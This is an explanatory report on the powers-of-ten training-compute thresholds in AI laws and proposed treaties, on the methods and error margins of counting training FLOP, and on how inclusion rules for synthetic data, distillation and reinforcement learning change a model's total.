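# Powers of ten and counting error in AI training-compute thresholds

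## Which numbers have been chosen as AI training thresholds?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic set in a law or a proposed treaty. If training an artificial intelligence model takes more than that amount, a duty, a legal presumption or a ban takes effect. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

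The totals are too long to write out, so lawmakers use powers of ten. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Because the scale works by multiplication, the midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 3.2×10^25, half an order of magnitude from either end. Running without pause, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in just under twelve days, 10^26 in less than four months and 10^27 in a little over three years.

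Legislators use training compute as a measurable proxy for what a model can do and the harm it might cause, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. It is also a single number that developers can estimate and largely predict before training ends, since they reserve the machines in advance.

### Limits in European and American law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds that figure. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The provider can challenge the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic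 risk.

The 10^25 threshold has been in dispute for more than a year. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the number unchanged. The amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skip Articles 51 to 55, which include the threshold. The rules on general-purpose models, with their threshold from 2023, became enforceable on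 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

A lower European threshold helps identify general-purpose AI models. The AI Act defines these models in words only, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a test based on whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers usually need about that much compute for a billion-parameter model if the training data is extensive, though it acknowledged that such models vary and that compute is an imperfect proxy. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech passes the test but is not a general-purpose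 model.

The Commission first suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the law was meant to cover. This is a reason to raise the threshold, but it does not by itself explain why the increase should be tenfold rather than, say, fourfold.

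In the United States the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that. For models trained mainly on biological-sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

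California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, used the same threshold of 10^26. It would have placed safety duties on developers of models above that threshold. It also set a separate threshold of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It is narrower and mainly concerns disclosure, but it keeps the same number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers counts too. The heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have annual revenues above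 $500 million. Compute spent on later fine-tuning and modification is added to the total for the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The threshold could change, since the statute provides for annual updates to its definitions.

### Limits in proposed treaties

Several research and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would stop or license the largest training runs. Writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four specify a threshold, while the others leave the number open and concentrate on how inspectors would verify an agreement.

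*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest outright limit, 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both set the ban at 10^27 FLOP.

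Three of the four proposals add a lower tier. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, and Scher would have inspectors monitor training from 10^22. In each case, the ban starts at exactly 100 times the compute at which supervision starts. Scher's draft also bans post-training (further work on a model after its main training run) above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's would require a licence for any post-training that increases a model's capabilities, but sets no numerical threshold. Some of the proposals also limit the speed of computing facilities, in operations per second.

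The table lists the totals, leaving speed limits aside.

| Rule or proposal | Date | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to assess and reduce it | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | July 2025 | 10^23 | Indication that the model is general-purpose | Published; not binding |
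| Commission guidelines, modified models | July 2025 | One third of the original model's compute | Indication that the modifier is a provider | Published; not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological-sequence data | October 2023 | 10^23 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
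| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 | Safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 1047, fine-tuning | 2024 | 3×10^25 | Safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Disclosure duties, heavier for large firms | Enacted |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 2025 | 10^23 | Ban | Proposal |
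| Scher and colleagues, lower tier | 2025 | 10^22 | Monitoring | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 2025 | 10^27 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues, lower tier | 2025 | 10^25 | Licence | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 | Ban | Proposal |
| Aguirre, lower tier | 2025 | 10^25 | Licence | Proposal |

The outright limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000. A training run on the 10,000 imaginary chips would exceed Scher's limit on its second day and Aguirre's after more than three years. The rules also differ in less extreme cases, such as a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. Scher and Al Ramiah would forbid it, while Miotti and Aguirre would let its developer apply for a licence. Under the AI Act, the developer could put it on the market but would have extra duties, and under SB 53 it would not count as a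 frontier model.

Choosing a threshold is difficult partly because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs for a given dangerous capability. A treaty would have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same risk, but a lower threshold is harder to police. They think inspectors could find most undeclared facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody was actively hiding them, but that detection gets much worse below that size. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a top speed close to the 10^15 operations a second assumed above. A thousand of them at full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days but would need three decades to pass 10^27.

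### How many of the values are round

Fourteen of the fifteen fixed totals in the table are exact powers of ten. The exception is SB 1047's 3×10^25. The EU's rule for modified models isn't counted because it is a fraction, although it can produce a fixed total, as explained below. The most common value is 10^25, which appears four times, followed by 10^23 and 10^26 with three each.

These fourteen figures come from fewer than fourteen separate decisions. Both Californian bills use the number already in the executive order, and Miotti and Aguirre have the same pair of limits. Even so, the pattern holds across authors with very different aims: a Commission trying to spare small developers, a White House asking for reports, and campaigners who want to prohibit the largest models. A drafter who puts a single digit in front of the power of ten can choose from nine values in every order of magnitude,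 including 2×10^25 and 7×10^25, but in these texts the digit is almost always one. The Commission itself requires more precision when it collects information. A provider that notifies it of a model above 10^25 must report the estimated compute to two significant figures, for instance as 2.3×10^25.

Both exceptions to the pattern apply to models modified after their original training. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning limit at 30 per cent of its main threshold, and the EU rule uses one third. On a logarithmic scale, either fraction falls close to the midpoint between two powers of ten, about half an order of magnitude from a round value.

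### The EU's one-third rule

Companies often take another firm's model and train it further. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

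Suppose a developer trained a model with 6×10^25 FLOP. Another company that retrains it would become a provider if it used 3×10^25 FLOP but not if it used 10^25, because the threshold for becoming a provider is 2×10^25 in this case. Since the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, the law would presume that the modified model also carries systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The new provider of a model without systemic risk has lighter obligations and needs to document only the modification.

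The Commission made the rule relative because running a given amount of new data through a model takes compute roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A fixed total would therefore have caught small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones. This supports using a fraction without settling which one. The Commission justifies one third by saying it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but that reasoning would support a quarter or a half about as well. It also expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

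The rule depends on how much compute went into the original model, which developers do not always disclose. If the company modifying the model can neither find out nor estimate this amount, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

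These substitutes can be far stricter than the rule they replace. In the example above, the limit would fall from 2×10^25 to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a sixth as much. The drop is steeper for a model just under the systemic-risk threshold. If the company modifying the model knows that its developer used 9×10^24 FLOP, the company may use up to 3×10^24 before the criterion applies. If the company does not know the developer's figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is ninety times lower.

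## How is training compute counted, and how accurate is the count?

A model's training compute can be estimated in two ways. The first uses the model's design and the amount of data to calculate how many operations the training required. The second uses the chips and their running time to calculate how many operations the hardware performed. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines. Providers may use either if the estimate stays within a 30 per cent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

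### Counting from the architecture

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token of training data, the chips run a forward pass through the model to predict the next token, then a backward pass to calculate how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction.

In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes four, because every layer of the model now needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, so that training can change them. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before. Both passes together take six operations per parameter per token,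 so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token that the model sees twice counts twice.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the derivation and its exceptions. The first layer needs one fewer backward calculation because there is nothing before it to correct. Changing the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the amount is negligible because developers usually do it once for a large batch of data. Frozen parameters, which a developer leaves unchanged during later training, need about four operations instead of six, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020),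 used the same reasoning as the formula, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation.

Meta published the numbers needed to apply the formula to its largest Llama 3.1 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) = 3.79×10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

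The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. The compute needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. OpenAI ignored them in the GPT-3 paper because they typically came to less than 10 per cent of the total. Meta trained its model mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with some 5 per cent of the training on passages of about 131,000. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which accounts for attention at these lengths, gives 4.06×10^25, nearly 7 per cent above the formula's result.

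That difference is easy to reconstruct from Epoch AI's operation counts for attention layers. If each token looks back over half the passage on average, the extra work as a share of 6 × N × D is

passage length × layers × width ÷ parameters

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Meta's model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so attention adds 4 per cent on passages of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent on passages of 131,072. Weighting the two by their shares of the training gives about 7 per cent and a total of 4.07×10^25.

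The chipmaker Nvidia counts 2.17×10^16 operations for one 8,192-token passage through the same model, which comes to 4.1×10^25 over the full data even without any long passages. Its figure is close to what the attention formula gives if each token is compared with the whole passage, including the later tokens that a language model can't use. The three totals for this model are within 9 per cent of each other. The simple formula would be much less accurate for a model trained mostly on very long documents, and Erben and colleagues recommend a fuller one if passages of more than 100,000 tokens become the norm.

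### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never has to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from their own memory and from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves.

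For the same Llama model, Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or about 78 days on 16,384 chips. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.1×10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range of utilisation for language models, so an outsider who knew everything except the utilisation could arrive at any of these totals:

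| Assumed utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the detailed count of 4.06×10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2×10^25 | 0.54 times |
| 30% | 3.3×10^25 | 0.81 times |
| 40% | 4.4×10^25 | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 5.5×10^25 | 1.35 times |
| 60% | 6.6×10^25 | 1.62 times |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, but assuming 35 per cent, roughly the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, limits the error to a factor of about 1.7 if the true figure lies within the range. The review *Llama 3 Paper* reports that Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent, which gives 4.2 to 4.7×10^25. Even 4.2×10^25 is slightly above the detailed architecture count, perhaps because the reported hours include time lost to failures and restarts.

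Developers usually measure utilisation by counting tokens, so the hardware and architecture methods are less independent than they look. Meta's earlier LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters processed about 380 tokens a second on each chip. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.48×10^14 operations a second, or 47.5 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46 per cent, which includes the operations used for attention. A hardware estimate based on such a figure repeats any mistake in the architecture formula. It is an independent check only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as comparable training runs.

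### The main sources of error

Some of the largest discrepancies come from differences in convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Nvidia counts this as two operations when it states peak speeds, and Epoch AI also counts two, but some researchers and some counting software count one. Mixing the conventions causes an error of exactly a factor of two. The error is easy to correct once noticed, and a rule that states the convention prevents it.

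Chips can also do more arithmetic than the model requires. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This adds two operations per parameter per token. The training-time formula for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, therefore uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*. The chips then perform a third more operations than the architecture formula gives. Both counts are correct, and a law's inclusion rule should determine which one applies.

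The number format matters only for hardware estimates. A chip works faster on numbers that it stores in fewer bits. According to Nvidia, the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones (FP8), so an outsider who wrongly assumes 8-bit training will double the estimate. The error can be larger for older chips such as the A100, whose peak ranges from 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers, a factor of 16. Datasheets also list a higher speed that applies only if many parameters are zero, but Epoch AI considers that figure irrelevant to training.

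Training compute is harder to count for experimental models with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in the formula could fall from 6 to 0.16 for large models of this kind. They calculate this by dividing 6 by the energy saving, which is about 38-fold. But the same study recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its format, and the number of operations falls by much less than the energy use.

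Sparse models can produce the largest error. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so most parameters are not used to process it. N in the formula should therefore be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, using the total would make the estimate 15 times too high. An outsider may know only the total, because developers do not always say how many parameters are active. The hardware method avoids this problem because idle parameters take up no chip time.

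Software tools called profilers can count operations as the training program runs, but Epoch AI tried several in 2022 and found none that met its needs for training. Those that measured only the forward pass worked, but most gave wrong counts when they also had to cover the backward pass, and some left out operations that their developers had not implemented. Epoch AI did not give a typical size for these errors. The tools may well have improved since then, and Erben and colleagues recommend a profiler for finding out which parameters a complicated model uses.

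### How closely the estimates agree

The often-repeated "factor of two or three" comes from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez charted the training compute of well-known models. They wrote that they "aim to be correct within a factor 2-3". This was a target for estimating other people's training compute from published papers, often with the help of the papers' authors. They had not measured their error against known totals. Where they lacked the details to count operations, they usually assumed 33 per cent utilisation, and they warned that this method could easily be wrong by a factor of two and occasionally more. For models from before 2012, which they added later, they aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

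Their appendix shows both methods for five models. The two results differ by about 7 per cent for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and by about 40 per cent for a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design. The other three differences fall in between. Some single estimates were much rougher. For a translation system, they knew which chips trained a research version but not which trained the production model. The production model had used between 100 and 1,000 times more data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times more compute. They multiplied the research version's compute by 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which could be about three times too high or too low even without other errors.

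Epoch AI repeated the comparison in its 2022 guide for a few models with enough published detail, and found that the methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues later compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and reported a difference of 1.4 times, plus or minus 0.68, and a correlation (R²) of 0.897. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation, differences of about twofold were not unusual in the sample. The high correlation mainly confirms that models with large totals by one method also have large totals by the other. It is weaker evidence about the error for any single model.

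These comparisons measure how closely two estimates agree, but both can still be wrong if, for example, they rely on the same misreported number of tokens or leave out the same stage of training. The samples also include only models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods, so these models are better documented than most. However, part of the gap between the methods comes from guessing the utilisation, which a developer doesn't need to guess. The figures of 1.4 and 1.7 are therefore a fair guide to the accuracy a well-informed outsider can achieve. They probably understate the error in an outsider's estimate for a secretive developer's model and overstate the error in a developer's own count.

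Epoch AI's current database has to include secretive developers too, and its error bands are much wider. Its methods page, *Estimation*, sorts entries into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Because the factor applies in both directions, even a "confident" range spans a factor of 9, almost a whole order of magnitude.

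An estimate graded "confident" may be more accurate than the factor of three that the grade allows, because Epoch AI has no narrower grade. It gives the same grade to a total that a developer reported outright, which it notes leaves little room for error, and to one that depends on a guess about utilisation. The grade also covers the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and reflects whichever recorded value is least certain.

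Outsiders' estimates get lower grades when developers don't publish all the details of a training run. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported one chip running for one week but not the number format, which alone could change the result by a factor of four. GPT-4 is in the "speculative" band because Epoch AI had to estimate the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. If the best estimate for such a model were 2×10^25 FLOP, the band would run from about 6×10^23 to 6×10^26.

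When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI can work backwards from a model's test scores. Researchers collect models with known training compute, fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and read off the compute that would explain the model's results. The estimate depends on the developer's methods being about as efficient as everyone else's. A firm with better algorithms or better data would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to test scores, since they are already based on an assumed relationship.

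### What the developer knows

A developer has records of nearly everything that an outsider must guess. It chose the number of parameters, its software counts the tokens, and it knows which chips it used, for how long and in which number format. The measured speed of the chips can vary little between training runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion operations a second on each H100, which is 56 per cent of the peak. The standard deviation across its training runs was 1.86 trillion, or about 0.3 per cent of the average.

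That figure shows how repeatable the measurement was, not how accurate it was. If the developers' formula gave a value for operations per token that was 5 per cent too low, the count for every run would be 5 per cent too low and the counts would still agree with each other. Erben and colleagues stress that neither method gives the exact number of operations, because driver settings, compilers and the chips' own instructions all affect what the hardware does. They nevertheless expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because it costs so much. Hardware failures are frequent in large clusters but have little effect. During the training of Llama 3, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by an estimated 1 per cent.

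OpenAI disclosed that training Image GPT, a model it announced in 2020, had taken roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, another Nvidia chip. It did not give the number format or the utilisation, so outsiders had to assume both. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company would probably have used them, and a utilisation of 30 per cent, which gave 8.1×10^21 FLOP. With 40 per cent, which Epoch AI also considered plausible in general, the estimate would have been 1.1×10^22 FLOP. OpenAI's engineers could have looked up both the format and the utilisation in their records.

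"A factor of two or three" is therefore a reasonable estimate of outsiders' error for a fairly well-documented model, but it is too low for an undocumented one and far too high for a developer counting its own model's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula and the more detailed counts are within 9 per cent of each other, and most of that gap comes from how they treat attention. I know of no published comparison of developers' internal counts with a fully independent measurement, so the typical error remains unmeasured. But I see no evidence that a competent developer would be wrong by a factor of two once a rule has fixed the counting conventions.

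### Estimating compute from electricity use

A regulator who doubts the developer's records needs another source of information. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the declared total with an estimate based on energy consumption, and researchers have since tested how much can be learned from a power meter.

Training produces a recognisable rhythm in power use because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. When the operator was not trying to hide, their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. An inspector could use the method to detect that training had taken place, but not to count the operations.

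Counting operations from electricity use is hard because the energy per operation is not constant. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this energy, measured on A100 chips, varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a further factor of 1.9 with the values in the data. A given amount of electricity could therefore correspond to very different amounts of arithmetic.

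They then calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from an inspector with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the hidden work was 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared number format over the same period. The ratio can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. The declared work in this worst case uses only 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, so the true total could be nearly four times what the operator declared.

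This is an upper limit for an operator who sets out to deceive, and an honest one would have no reason to come near it. The largest amount that could stay hidden falls sharply, to 5.9 per cent of the machine's capacity, if inspectors can rerun the declared work under known conditions instead of only reading a meter, and if the operator also accepts several other restrictions.

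## How much does the total depend on which computation is included?

Even a developer with perfect logs has to decide which entries count toward a model's training compute. Suppose a company uses 7×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It uses another 1×10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the company adjusts its parameters according to the results. It also uses 2.5×10^24 to generate synthetic data (machine-generated training text) with existing models, and it keeps this data private.

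All three amounts count under the European Commission's guidelines, so the total is 10.5×10^24 FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the law would presume that the model poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would leave out the synthetic data, because the company could reuse it to train other models. Their total is 8×10^24, a fifth below the threshold. Two companies with identical models could therefore report totals 31 per cent apart without either making a mistake.

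The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider counts cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate data. For other models, training compute includes only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, which seems to exclude generating synthetic data beforehand. Epoch AI's database also leaves out compute for synthetic data, so it would list the invented model at 8×10^24 FLOP. Its figures therefore follow a different inclusion rule from the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

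### Four sets of rules

The Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions that it may change as technology develops. Erben and colleagues instead count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The other two sets of rules were not written for the AI Act. In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its *Issue Brief*, a short list of principles with several exclusions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that some of those exclusions are loopholes. It would count everything a developer spends on a project except open resources obtained free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society.

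| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excludes if reusable | No rule | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excludes | Excludes | No rule | Excludes if free from others |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Counts |
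| Training a teacher model | Excludes | Excludes | No rule | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Excludes | Excludes, with exceptions | No rule | Counts by general rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts by general rule | Counts | No rule | Counts by general rule, unless only for safety |
| Merged models | Adds them up | Adds up unique compute; takes the largest for a mixture of experts | Adds them up if trained together afterwards | Adds them up by general rule, except free models from others |
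| Recomputed activations | Excludes | No explicit rule | Excludes | Counts |

### Synthetic data and discarded work

Generating synthetic data can take a large amount of compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft language model, it took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a relatively extreme case.

Discarded samples can increase the total considerably. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find those 10. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model that generates the samples is as large as the one being trained, and all samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the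 chosen 10 takes 60. This part of the training comes to 260 units under the Commission's rule, 80 if the developer counts only the samples it kept, and 60 if it leaves out generation.

Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Like human-written text, synthetic text keeps its value after the training run, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model wrote it. The compute behind each useful sample also depends on how many samples the developer rejected. But they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. For EU purposes, the Commission's reading therefore has more support in the text.

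The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This creates an odd incentive to publish synthetic data. If the invented company did so, its total would apparently fall from 10.5×10^24 to 8×10^24 FLOP, although the work and the model would be the same. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar problem and suggest that regulators could still count a resource if the same developer released it shortly before starting work on the model, for instance within six months.

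The four sources disagree more about failed experiments. The Commission excludes research that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, and the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that rejected versions are an integral part of development, since developers often train several versions and pick the best one.

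Company accounts give a rough idea of how much the total can vary. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development spending on compute that went into the final training of released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. If operations were proportional to spending, and each company counted all its research compute towards the models it released, the totals would be about four to ten times the compute of the final runs.

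That range probably overstates the effect of counting everything. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. Some of the spending goes to basic research that isn't tied to a particular model, and Casper and colleagues accept that the boundary will sometimes be unclear. Even so, the choice of which computation to include could change the total much more than the choice between the hardware and architecture methods of counting.

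### Teacher models and reward models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI distinguishes between the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher and to run the teacher to produce the outputs. It gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Including the teacher's training would make the student's total more than thirty times larger.

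The Commission excludes the teacher's training, and so do Erben and colleagues, who would count only the compute for running the teacher. They doubt that anyone can work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributes to improvements in the student. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, and they give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's abilities.

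A teacher model can also have several students. Meta, for instance, used one large model to train two smaller Llama 4 models. A regulator that counts the teacher's compute would have to choose whether to add all of it to each student's total or divide it between them, and Casper and colleagues don't give a formula for this.

Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them, but its general principle seems to include the compute used to run them. Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to run a reward model when its scores are specific to the model in training. They would count the compute used to train an auxiliary model only if it and the main model train each other, as in some image generators where one network makes pictures and the other is trained to detect fakes.

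Little public information exists on how much compute reward models use. A related technique, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, can take very little. Erben and colleagues calculate that it took about 5×10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 405B. The original training had taken about 80,000 times as much, so no plausible rule for counting this step could change whether the model crosses a threshold.

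### Reinforcement learning and recomputation

Reinforcement learning involves both generating text and updating parameters, so its total depends on whether both are counted. Generating each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, as *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) sets out, and comparing the answer with a fixed reference model takes another two. Updating the parameters takes the usual six. A developer that trains on every answer therefore uses about eight operations per parameter per token, or ten with the reference model, and more if it discards some answers or runs a large reward model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) proposes reporting generation, updating and feedback separately alongside the total.

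Generating training data can take more computation than everything else combined. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learnt by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move and that training on the move took 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out 99.8 per cent of the computation. They count the search because the positions it produced depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model.

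The rules also differ on whether safety training counts. Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to avoid it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities, and the two are hard to separate. Under the Commission's rule, this training counts because it updates the parameters, but tests for dangerous behaviour don't count.

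Erben and colleagues would also not require detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. In the invented model, reinforcement learning is 12.5 per cent of their total of 8×10^24 FLOP, so on a generous reading the company could report only 7×10^24. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter and accepts approximations only if they change the total by less than 5 per cent.

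Recomputation raises the total without any extra data or training steps. If a developer saves memory by recalculating all the intermediate results, called activations, the hardware performs eight operations for every six in the formula. The Forum excludes this work because it only makes up for limited memory and does not improve the model. Casper and colleagues would include it because they think developers should count the operations the hardware performs.

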